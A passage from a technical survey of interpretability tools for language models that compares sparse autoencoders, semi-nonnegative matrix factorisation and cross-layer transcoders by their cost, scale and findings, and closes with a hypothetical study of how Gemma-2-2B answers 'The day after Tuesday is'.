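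Goodfire's CLT had 589,824 features and an L0 of 79, and it matched GPT-2's top prediction 59% of the time. The researchers used the 1711 prompt to choose the most influential features, then ran about a hundred prompts with different starting years. To measure how much a feature promotes each possible answer, they summed its decoder directions across all layers, multiplied the sum by the feature's activation, and took the dot product with the answer's output vector.

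The CLT produced relevant features without the task-specific experiments the earlier study needed, but many of them matched the known neurons poorly because they applied to only a few starting years or largely ignored the year. The feature that most influenced the answer "18" was active on later dates in ordinary text, including one in Roman numerals. On the test prompts, however, it mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 after 90. Another fairly influential feature even promoted small numbers.

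Goodfire notes that the narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons do. One would expect this if the CLT replaced a general computation with special cases, but the way the comparison was done could also explain it. The researchers chose all the features from a single prompt. They also measured each feature in isolation, so several features that look wrong could still combine to give the right answer. They designed the comparison to match the earlier analysis of neurons, and adding up decoder directions from many layers may not suit a CLT. Ablating the features would have been a better test of whether GPT-2 uses them.

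### Circuits made of neurons

The year task was simpler to describe in terms of the model's own neurons than in terms of learned features. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's subject–verb agreement. It is therefore unclear whether circuit tracing needs a learned dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and per-layer transcoders with a baseline of neurons. They kept only neurons with activations above a threshold, set the rest to zero, and tried many thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder had a substantially better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than the neurons, and did substantially better on two measures of interpretability that use language models as judges.

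The two results address different questions. The baseline tests whether a few strongly active neurons can replace whole MLPs on general text, while Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter to one behaviour and ranked them by their contribution to it instead of by activation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.2 and changes the output by 10 per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 3 and changes the output by 0.1 per unit. Their contributions are 2 and 0.3, but an activation threshold of 1 would remove the first neuron and keep the second.

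Neurons avoid several of the problems that learned features have. They don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, and they leave no reconstruction error when the circuit includes all of them. Each neuron writes only at its own layer, so it can't skip over a later MLP as a CLT feature can. But each neuron's contribution to the circuit still has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept that is repeated across many layers will appear many times in the circuit.

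Researchers may not need a learned dictionary to find the parts of a model responsible for a narrow behaviour that they can specify in advance. The case for a dictionary is stronger when they want to study the model's computation on an arbitrary prompt without knowing what to look for. But Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method would also work with neurons in place of CLT features, and they expect graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of useful findings.

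## Data, computing cost and scale

A model's neurons come with its weights, but researchers must compute the features of an SAE, SNMF or CLT before studying them. The computation ranges from a small calculation on 200 sentences to thousands of hours on high-end AI processors.

### The sizes for Gemma-2-2B

Researchers have applied all three methods to Gemma-2-2B. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), and each of its 26 layers has 9,216 neurons.

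An SAE with 16,384 features has an encoder template and a decoder direction for each feature, and each of these has 2,304 entries:

2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75 million weights

Per-layer transcoders of the same width need 26 such pairs of matrices, or about 2 billion weights. A CLT has the same 26 encoders but many more decoders. Features in the first layer write to all 26 layers, those in the second layer write to 25, and so on, which makes 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 decoder matrices:

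(26 + 351) × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 14.2 billion weights

SNMF has no encoder, and its 1% rule leaves each feature with about 92 neurons.

| Tool | Layers covered | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 1 | 100 | 9,200 |
| SAE | 1 | 16,384 | 75 million |
| Per-layer transcoders | 26 | 425,984 | 2 billion |
| CLT | 26 | 425,984 | 14.2 billion |

The CLT is several times larger than Gemma-2-2B. Training it takes more memory than storing it because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps a gradient and two running averages for every weight, as well as the weight itself. At four bytes per number, this comes to 16 bytes per weight, or 1.2 GB for the SAE and 228 GB for the CLT. A processor with 80 GB of memory can train the SAE, but researchers have to split the CLT across several.

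### Training text and computing time

SAEs and transcoders are trained on billions of tokens. Among the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, those with about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens and those with about a million features on 16 billion. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) used 3.2 billion tokens to train transcoders on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, because the reconstruction error had stopped improving by that point. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the research model 18L and about 16 billion for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

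General dictionaries need this much text because many concepts are rare. A concept that appears once in a million tokens will appear about 4,000 times in 4 billion tokens and probably not at all in 200 sentences. Token order also matters. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results when they didn't shuffle the tokens, since neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same things.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token, if the calculation uses every weight. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of CLTs for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that Nvidia's H100 processors run at half their maximum speed:

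| Model | Features | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The second CLT would take 18 times as much compute as the first. Using more features and more text accounts for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the larger model, in which each feature has longer vectors and writes to more layers.

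At the same speed, the CLT with 16,384 features per layer would take about 47 hours to train on a billion tokens, and the SAE of that width would take about one hour on 4 billion. Running Gemma 2 2B to produce the activations would take several times longer than training that single SAE. But an SAE with a million features has 4.8 billion weights, and training it on 16 billion tokens takes about 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is more than the estimate for the Gemma 2 2B CLT, although the SAE describes only one layer.

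Actual runs can take much longer than such estimates. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on 307 million tokens, with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or about 141 H100 hours. The rule of thumb gives about 21 H100 hours for this run, assuming the H100s work at half their maximum speed. Moving data between processors and loading activations could account for part of the difference.

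Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) report much lower computing requirements in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. For Gemma-2-2B, they report training times of 8.2 hours for SAEs and 34.4 hours for a CLT, each with a billion tokens on a single A100, an older Nvidia processor. A CLT with their 36,864 features per layer has 32 billion weights and should take about 170 hours even with the A100 running at full speed. Unless their code skips most of the computation for inactive features, the CLT figure is hard to explain and risky to plan a project around.

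### CLTs and per-layer transcoders at equal cost

With the same number of features, a CLT for a model with L layers has (L + 3)/4 times as many weights as a set of per-layer transcoders. The ratio is 3.75 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, 7.25 for Gemma-2-2B and almost 26 for a model with 100 layers. A CLT is therefore worth training only if it does as well as per-layer transcoders with far fewer features, and this difference has to be larger for deeper models.

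Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The GPT-2 experiments by Lindsey and colleagues support this finding. Their CLTs scored higher with a quarter as many features, which takes about as much compute in a model with 12 layers. Whether the advantage holds for much deeper models is unclear.

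Training compute also doesn't account for engineering effort. In the setup that Ameisen and colleagues used, each processor does the same amount of arithmetic for a CLT as for per-layer transcoders, but a CLT requires more data to be sent between processors, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. They accept that another group may find per-layer transcoders easier to build or a better use of resources, and expect such a group to find interesting results with them.

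Ameisen and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of a CLT might come from shared linear maps between layers, which all features would use, so each feature would need only one decoder direction of its own. They had not tried this design. For Gemma-2-2B, it would need 325 maps with 5.3 million weights each, and the total would fall from 14.2 billion weights to about 3.7 billion.

### What CLT-Forge saves

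CLT-Forge, the open-source library that Draye and colleagues used for their Llama run, reduces three of the costs of training a CLT.

CLT-Forge saves the most arithmetic by skipping inactive features. An ordinary matrix multiplication includes every feature's decoder directions, including those of inactive features. CLT-Forge can instead look up the directions of the active features and add only those. Looking up scattered rows is slow, so this is faster only when few features are active. With 65,536 features, the break-even point was about 100 active features, and the Llama CLT fell below that a third of the way through training. The library switches methods automatically based on the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented this skipping, but estimated that it could in principle cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 13 for Gemma-2-2B.

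The library also splits the features among processors, so each processor stores only part of the CLT. Simpler software copies the whole CLT to every processor, which limits the CLT's size to what one processor can hold.

The third saving is in storage. Training a CLT requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, and recording them once takes less computation than rerunning the language model each time they are needed. For the Llama run, the recordings would have filled about 20 terabytes. CLT-Forge rounds each number to eight bits and compresses the result, which Draye and colleagues say reduced the total to about 4 terabytes. Elsewhere they give the maximum saving as a factor of 3.6, which would leave 5.6 terabytes. The rounding introduces a 12.5% error into the activations the CLT learns from.

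Even with these savings, training a CLT for a model with a billion parameters took eight expensive processors most of a day. Draye and colleagues list training cost and memory among the method's main limitations.

### Why SNMF needs so little

In the main experiments by Shafran and colleagues, SNMF used 200 generated sentences on 20 concepts and produced 100 to 400 features per layer. The number of training rounds depended on how they chose the starting values:

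| Starting values | Average rounds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1,484 | 1,202 |
| Singular value decomposition | 2,474 | 2,068 |
| Random | 3,325 | 2,975 |

These averages cover the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Their standard deviations are large, so the number of rounds for one layer is a poor guide to how long the next will take to fit.

Running thousands of rounds is practical because each one requires little computation. If the 200 sentences contain 4,000 tokens, a round for one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 100 features takes roughly 15 billion operations. At that rate, 3,325 rounds take about 5 × 10¹³ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than training the 16,384-feature SAE on 4 billion tokens takes.

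Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation can use less data because researchers can choose the text. A researcher interested in violins would have to process a great many tokens of general text to collect a few hundred about violins. Sentences written about violins supply those tokens directly, and the factorisation doesn't need features for unrelated topics such as tax law or football.

The same choice limits what SNMF can find, so someone who wants to study a concept missing from those 200 sentences usually has to collect new text and fit new features. Suslik and colleagues did this in their work on erasing knowledge. For each concept, they factorised every layer separately, using text about that concept together with neutral text, which makes 26 factorisations per concept for Gemma-2-2B. Each factorisation takes little compute, but the process has to be repeated for each new concept, whereas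 a trained SAE's features can be used on any text.

Adding more SNMF features without adding text soon stops helping. With as many features as tokens and no limit on neurons, SNMF could copy each token's activations into a separate feature. The error would be zero, but the features would show nothing about what tokens have in common. The 1% limit on neurons prevents exact copying, but features can still fit individual tokens instead of patterns shared across them. With 4,000 tokens and 400 features, there are already only ten tokens per feature on average.

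### Scaling SNMF up

Shafran and colleagues did not test SNMF with thousands of features, and say that doing so would take additional engineering. One obstacle is the coefficient matrix, which has an entry for every feature on every token. With 16,384 features and 4 billion tokens, it would take up about 260 terabytes. *DUNE* used semi-NMF as a baseline with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The implementation kept the whole matrix in the processor's memory, so the researchers fitted semi-NMF on a sample of only 400,000 tokens.

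Online factorisation avoids storing the full activation matrix. Shafran and colleagues cite a 2010 method by Mairal and co-authors that processes data in small batches. It suits SNMF because the formula for the features uses the activations A and the coefficient matrix Y only in the products AYᵀ and YYᵀ, both of which are sums over tokens. An online version could therefore take one batch of text, compute its coefficients with the features held fixed, add the batch's contribution to the two running sums, and discard the batch. For 16,384 features of Gemma-2-2B's neurons, the two sums contain about 420 million numbers and fit in 1.7 GB, however much text the researcher uses.

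This would solve the memory problem but create other problems. The features keep changing, so the amounts computed for early batches go out of date, and the running sums have to give those batches less weight. Finding nonnegative amounts for each new token takes repeated updates, whereas an SAE's encoder needs a single pass. Researchers would also lose the full coefficient matrix, but they could still keep the passages with the largest amounts for each feature, as they do for SAEs.

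The quality of the features on general text is harder to predict. General text contains far more concepts than 200 chosen sentences, and 92 neurons per feature may not be the right limit for it. SNMF's low compute requirement therefore applies to a small, targeted analysis, and nobody knows how much compute a general SNMF dictionary would need or how well it would work.

### Returns from larger dictionaries

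With SAEs and transcoders, researchers can buy more features by spending more on training, but they may not get many more that a second training run would also find. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in a transcoder trained from another random seed:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share |
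|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

Quadrupling the width from 256,000 to a million, the last and most compute-intensive step, added only 1,600 matched features. The extra width therefore does little for anyone who wants features that don't depend on the seed, though many features without a match may still be interpretable.

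Using the model's own neurons as a baseline takes much less compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. For a residual stream as wide as Gemma-2-2B's, such a map has 5.3 million weights, a fourteenth as many as a 16,384-feature transcoder for one layer. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures.

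In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, neurons had higher replacement scores than one family of transcoders but lower scores than the Gemma Scope transcoders. A well-trained transcoder can therefore improve these graphs enough to justify the computation needed to train it, but a mediocre one may do worse than the model's existing neurons.

### Dictionaries that researchers can download

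Few users have to pay for training, because several groups have published their dictionaries and software.

| Resource | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, including 2B and 9B | SAEs, with transcoders for the 2B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and some CLTs |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs |
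| circuit-tracer | models with compatible transcoders | software that computes and prunes attribution graphs |
| CLT-Forge | demonstrated on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | software that trains and analyses CLTs |
| Neuronpedia | many of the models above | a website for browsing features, steering and viewing graphs |

The first collection, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), consists mainly of SAEs. Its paper raises the possibility that transcoders scale less well than SAEs to larger models and to gated MLPs, but also lists errors in the code as an explanation for its results.

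The second collection was a much larger undertaking, for which Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total. The uncompressed recordings for the Llama CLT would have filled about one five-thousandth of that space. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes a permissive licence, so other groups can build on the weights. The SAEs for Gemma 3 4B have between about 16,000 and a million features. Google's download page for the chat version, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features, and 30 to 60 active at a time, for most purposes.

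A dictionary works only for the model, and usually the layer, it was trained on. The Gemma 2 SAEs were of no use for Gemma 3, so Google DeepMind had to train a new suite. Related models can share some of the training, since the team made the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the ones for the base models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so future models may not all get their own suite.

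In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported no known public transcoders for Gemma-2-9B or Llama 3.1 8B. A year later, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including Llama 3.1. For SNMF, Shafran and colleagues published their code, and users fit features to their own text. SNMF is therefore practical for models without a published dictionary, as long as their weights are available.

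### The time it takes to read the results

Training produces unlabelled features, which a person or a language model then has to interpret. A researcher could label 100 SNMF features in one layer by reading the main passages for each. The CLT in the example has 425,984 features, so labelling them all takes hundreds of thousands of requests to a language model. CLT-Forge collects the passages for all features in one pass over a body of text, for instance 10 million tokens, and can write the labelling prompts automatically. Public SAEs often have labels on Neuronpedia, but a careful user still has to check the ones they rely on.

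Each prompt needs its own attribution graph, and the software runs one backward pass through the model for each active feature it traces. With a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt takes about a thousand passes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting from the output and tracing only the most influential features.

Software can produce a graph faster than people can interpret it. According to Ameisen and colleagues, even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret at once. They built an interactive viewer to follow individual paths, but they still group features by hand and run experiments to check their findings.

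*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a team has to study about four graphs to find one that explains something, and these analysts were experts using tools they had built themselves.

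## Choosing among the three and using them together

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) answer different questions about a model.

| | SAE | SNMF | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | usually the residual stream at one point | the neuron activations of one MLP layer | the outputs of all MLP layers |
| Scope | whatever earlier blocks have written, at one depth | one layer, and mainly the kind of text used for fitting | steps from layer to layer on one prompt, with attention held fixed |
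| Grounding | learned directions with no list of neurons | weighted groups of the model's own neurons | learned features in a substitute for the MLPs |
| Training need | billions of tokens, or a public dictionary | a few hundred sentences, with a new fit for each topic | billions of tokens and far more weights, or one of the few public CLTs |
| Scalability | 16 million features for GPT-4 | no published test with thousands of features | 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but size grows with the square of depth |
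| Question it suits | What does the model represent here? | Which neurons write this? | Through which steps did the model reach this answer? |

The choice is less clear at a single MLP layer, where a researcher could use an SAE trained on the layer's output, SNMF or a transcoder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an SAE with a transcoder on a model built so that only a fixed number of neurons are active at once. The MLP's output is the sum of those neurons' output directions, so the correct features are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one was 52.6% higher.

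This favours transcoders for studying what an MLP does, probably because they are also given its input. But this model, unlike ordinary ones, was built so that the neurons themselves are the correct features, and nobody would need a learned dictionary to find them.

### Comparing features in one space

SNMF and a CLT both describe an MLP layer's output as a weighted sum of directions, so we can compare their features directly. We derived the calculations below from the definitions of the methods, and no published study seems to have used them to combine the two.

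Let m be the output of one MLP layer on one token. SNMF approximates the neuron activations as Zy, and multiplying by the layer's output matrix gives

m ≈ W_V Z y = y₁f₁ + y₂f₂ + …

A CLT approximates the same vector as

m ≈ t₁d₁ + t₂d₂ + …

Here t₁ and t₂ are the amounts of the CLT features, and d₁ and d₂ are the directions they write to this layer's output. The sum includes features that read at earlier layers.

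The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between each f and each d. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. Even the best match among 400,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Real features share some common directions, so the cosine between features for unrelated topics would be a fairer baseline.

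Matching a feature only to its closest counterpart from another method can mislead. In the earlier three-neuron example, SNMF feature 1 writes (1, −1), feature 2 writes (1, 2), and the token that contains both has the output (2, 1). Suppose a CLT has one feature that writes (2, 1) on this token. Both descriptions are exact, but the CLT feature has a cosine of 0.80 with SNMF feature 2 and only 0.32 with feature 1. A researcher who checked only the closest match would miss that the CLT feature combines both SNMF features.

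Researchers also need to compare the amounts over many tokens. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neurons can write the same direction. If an SNMF group and a CLT feature write the same direction on different tokens, other neurons must produce what the CLT feature describes.

A match between a CLT feature and an SNMF group is most useful when the feature reads at a much earlier layer than the group's. Suppose a feature reads at layer 3 and writes to the MLP output of layer 18. In the real model, only layer 18's neurons can write that output. If an SNMF group there writes nearly the same direction on the same tokens, its neurons are the likely source, and a researcher can look for what activates them. If they are activated by something the model computed between layers 3 and 18, the CLT has skipped a step.

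SNMF can also help to explain an SAE feature. An SAE feature's score splits into one term for each earlier block. If w is the feature's encoder vector, the term for one MLP layer is

w·m ≈ y₁(w·f₁) + y₂(w·f₂) + …

If w is (1, 1), SNMF feature 1 contributes 0 to the score in the example and feature 2 contributes 3, and their sum is w·(2, 1) = 3. So feature 1 is present on the token but has no direct effect on this SAE feature.

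The same product works for each neuron separately, with no reconstruction error. SNMF therefore adds only the grouping of neurons, which helps if a few groups with clear meanings can replace thousands of small terms.

Gemma 2 needs a correction because it normalises each MLP output before adding it to the stream. It divides the output by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. With these factors in a list g, SNMF feature f adds

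y × (g × f) / s

to the stream, where g × f multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The factors in g are the same for every token, but s changes from token to token. Researchers can record s on the prompt and hold it fixed, as attribution graphs do with other normalisation steps. They also have to check whether the CLT predicts MLP outputs before or after this step, because the two sets of directions are comparable only at the same point.

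Holding s fixed hides one effect of an ablation. If an output has two perpendicular parts of equal length and we remove one, s falls by a factor of 1.41. Normalisation then makes the remaining part 1.41 times as large as before, although its neurons have not changed.

### An illustrative study: the day after Tuesday

For example, a researcher might study the prompt "The day after Tuesday is" in Gemma-2-2B, for which all three kinds of tool exist. The library *circuit-tracer* supports two CLTs for the model, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and a set of per-layer transcoders. All outcomes below are hypothetical.

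The researcher first needs a measure and some controls. The measure could be the logit for "Wednesday" minus the highest logit among the other six days. If this difference isn't positive, the model doesn't favour "Wednesday", and there is no correct answer to explain. The controls could be the same sentence with other days, and "The day before Tuesday is", which names the same day but has a different answer.

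**What the model represents.** SAEs at several depths can suggest which concepts to look for. For the prompt "The day after Tuesday is", they might show a "Tuesday" feature active on that word in early layers and a "Wednesday" feature that becomes active on "is" around layer 16. If the "Wednesday" feature is just as active on "The day before Tuesday is", it probably responds to weekdays in general.

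Features active on most text are also poor leads. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which studies public SAEs for this model, calls a feature dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens. If no "Wednesday" feature appears, a linear probe can help show whether the SAE missed the information.

In a hypothetical CLT graph, "Tuesday" features and "day after" features both promote "say Wednesday" features, which write mainly to layers 18 to 21. Large error nodes along this proposed path would count against it. An important intermediate step in a per-layer transcoder graph would also count against it, because CLTs can skip steps.

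The researcher can also turn off the "Tuesday" features in the original model. If the "say Wednesday" features stay active, either the proposed connection is wrong or another route has made up for the loss. Even a correct graph wouldn't explain why attention moved information from "Tuesday" to "is".

**The neurons involved.** The researcher then fits SNMF at layers 18 to 21, using sentences about days mixed with other text and leaving out the test prompts. One group of neurons at layer 18 might write in nearly the same direction as a "say Wednesday" feature and be strongly active on "is". If fits from other random starts give different neurons, the group isn't reliable enough to use. If the group is equally active for all seven answers, it may represent weekdays in general, like the neurons that Shafran and colleagues amplified in GPT-2 Large. They didn't ablate those neurons, and Gemma-2-2B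 may handle weekdays differently.

**A test in the original model.** Finally, the researcher sets the group's activations on "is" to their average over the control prompts and measures the leads again. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Neurons ablated at layer 18 | Wednesday's lead after "The day after Tuesday is" | Monday's lead after "The day before Tuesday is" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.5 |
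| The SNMF group | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Equally many random neurons with similar activations | 3.7 | 3.2 |

These results would support the claim that the group helps the model answer "Wednesday" here. If the random neurons reduced Wednesday's lead just as much, the ablation would show only that damage to layer 18 hurts the answer. If ablating the group reduced both leads, its neurons might help name days in general. If neither lead changed, the path could be wrong, or the model could have a substitute for the group.

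The random neurons are an important control because almost any large change can suppress an answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) changed groups of CLT features in Gemma-2-2B on four sets of prompts. In three of the four, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing features chosen for their meaning, but didn't lead the model to any particular new answer.

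A swap is therefore a stricter test than an ablation. The researcher could copy the group's activations from "The day after Friday is" into the Tuesday prompt and see whether the answer moves towards "Saturday". If it doesn't, the group isn't ruled out, since the copied activations may be too weak to override the rest of the residual stream.

Ablation tests whether the group is necessary, the "before" prompt tests whether its effect is specific, and the swap partly tests whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues recommend these three checks for SAE features. None of them tests the whole path, so the researcher should also check that the ablation weakens the later features that the graph connects to the group. If Wednesday's lead falls while those features stay the same, the neurons matter but the proposed path is wrong.

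### Grouping the features of a graph automatically

The CLT step would take the most reading. A graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B contains between 600 and 5,000 CLT features, according to Birardi and Paulo, and researchers have to sort them into supernodes. This is difficult partly because a feature's activity on a single prompt can be ambiguous. For example, one feature was active on "is" in a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it could have been a detector for the word "is".

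Birardi and Paulo resolve such cases with *probe prompting*. A language model writes four or five related prompts, and software records where each feature is most active on them. The feature in the example responded to "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital", so fixed rules classified it as one that promotes "capital". Other rules identify features that respond to one word, to a family of related words, or broadly across the prompt. Features with the same role and name become one supernode.

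On the Dallas prompt, the automatic rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version had 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version scores higher partly because it includes far more features, but the human version is much quicker to read.

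The swap tests are better evidence that the groups mean what their names suggest. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one item, such as Indiana and its capital, and amplified those for another, such as Minnesota. They counted a success if the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer:

| Prompts | Pairs | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
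| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and reported the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison between columns is fair. But the success rates are closer to upper limits than to what a user would get on the first try.

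A smaller test measured whether each set of features could change the answers for 49 other states to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, the human groups for 38 and random features for none. Amplifying about 100 of the most influential features in the graph, regardless of meaning, succeeded for six. Influence in a graph is therefore a poor guide to which features will together produce a new answer.

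Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules on pilot graphs and didn't test how sensitive the results are to the thresholds. All four sets of prompts require the model to combine two facts. The weekday prompt has a different structure, so the rules might need changing for it.

A simpler approach is to let a language model sort the features by their labels. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature, propose groups for the 50 most influential ones, assign the rest in batches, and then merge or discard groups. This cost about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. They cite an estimate that a person takes one to two hours to annotate a graph.

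The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups and 66.6% for human ones. When it had to pick out passages that activate a group's features, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both. The first test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, and people may deliberately group features that look different but play the same role on the prompt.

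Patel and colleagues also tested whether their method finds an intermediate step, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin. It found the step on 97 of 100 prompts, and suppressing the group it found made the correct answer less likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method leaves out each feature's layer and position and the graph's edges, all of which a person would use.

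Because this takes few resources, researchers can search for interesting graphs as well as annotate chosen ones. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten graphs, and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be a case of planning ahead, but Patel and colleagues didn't test it by intervening.

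*ADAG* (2026) uses information that labels leave out. It measures how similar two features are in what drives them and in what they affect, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Two features with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score only 0.18, and two with opposite effects on the output score zero. A clustering algorithm then groups features that have high scores with each other, so features that share a topic but push the answer in different directions tend to be in different groups.

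For the weekday study, a researcher could first group the graph's features by label and then check the groups against the edges. The check would separate, for example, "Tuesday" features that promote "Wednesday" from those that promote "Tuesday" again.

### Other combinations in published work

Researchers have used per-layer transcoders to check cross-layer transcoders, as in the MIT licence example. Comparing the two graphs shows which step to test in the model, but not which graph is right.

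Barez and colleagues describe a combination that makes CLT graphs smaller. Draye and co-authors fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to fewer tokens, with little loss of performance. Fewer components then linked one feature to another in the graphs. However, the graphs describe the fine-tuned model, which may not work in quite the same way as the original.

No published study seems to combine SNMF with SAEs or transcoders. The closest work is Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoder features with single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary and 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations, with the largest shares in the 27B model.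 They were rare in early layers.

Neuron features were also far more reproducible than the rest. In a transcoder with 32,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed, compared with about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder with a million features, more than half of the 22,000 matched features were not neuron features, so their conclusion that only neuron features recur is too strong.

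SNMF could help identify those other features. Some may correspond to small groups of neurons, which a comparison with single neurons would miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that changes to training can turn these features into combinations of a few neurons, with little loss of reconstruction quality. Researchers could compare such a transcoder with SNMF neuron by neuron, without first converting the groups to directions in the stream.

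### When one method may be enough

Barez and colleagues argue that a finding is stronger if several SAE designs agree on it. The same argument supports using different kinds of tools, but its strength depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 20% of prompts. Both will be wrong on 4% of prompts if their errors are independent, but on as many as 20% if the same unusual text causes both to fail.

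SAEs and CLTs are likely to share some errors. Both are trained on large bodies of general text to keep few features active, so both may miss rare concepts or merge concepts that usually appear together. SNMF has no penalty on active features, but the researcher chooses the text it is fitted to. In the weekday study, the researcher would choose sentences about days because of the SAE and CLT results, and fitting SNMF to those sentences would almost certainly produce groups about days. Finding such a group would therefore be little evidence for the path. The evidence would have to come from the group's match with particular CLT directions and from the ablation.

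Labels are another source of false agreement. A language model may give the label "Tuesday" both to an SAE feature that responds to the word and to a CLT feature that promotes it as the next token. It may also give different labels to two features that do the same thing. Comparing the features' directions and the tokens that activate them takes more work but doesn't depend on how a language model phrased its labels.

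A narrower question, such as whether layer 16 contains the answer "Wednesday", may need no dictionary, because a linear probe can test it directly. Lindsey and colleagues describe probes as highly effective for finding concepts. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researcher would still need an intervention to show that the information affects the answer.

Circuits made of individual neurons compete more directly with the combined workflow. The researcher could rank the neurons in layers 18 to 21 by their estimated contribution to Wednesday's lead, without a CLT or SNMF. The ablation table should therefore include a row for the top-ranked neurons, equal in number to those in the SNMF group. If ablating them reduced Wednesday's lead more than ablating the SNMF group did, without changing Monday's, the grouping would have added little to the search for the responsible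 neurons, though it might still make them easier to interpret.

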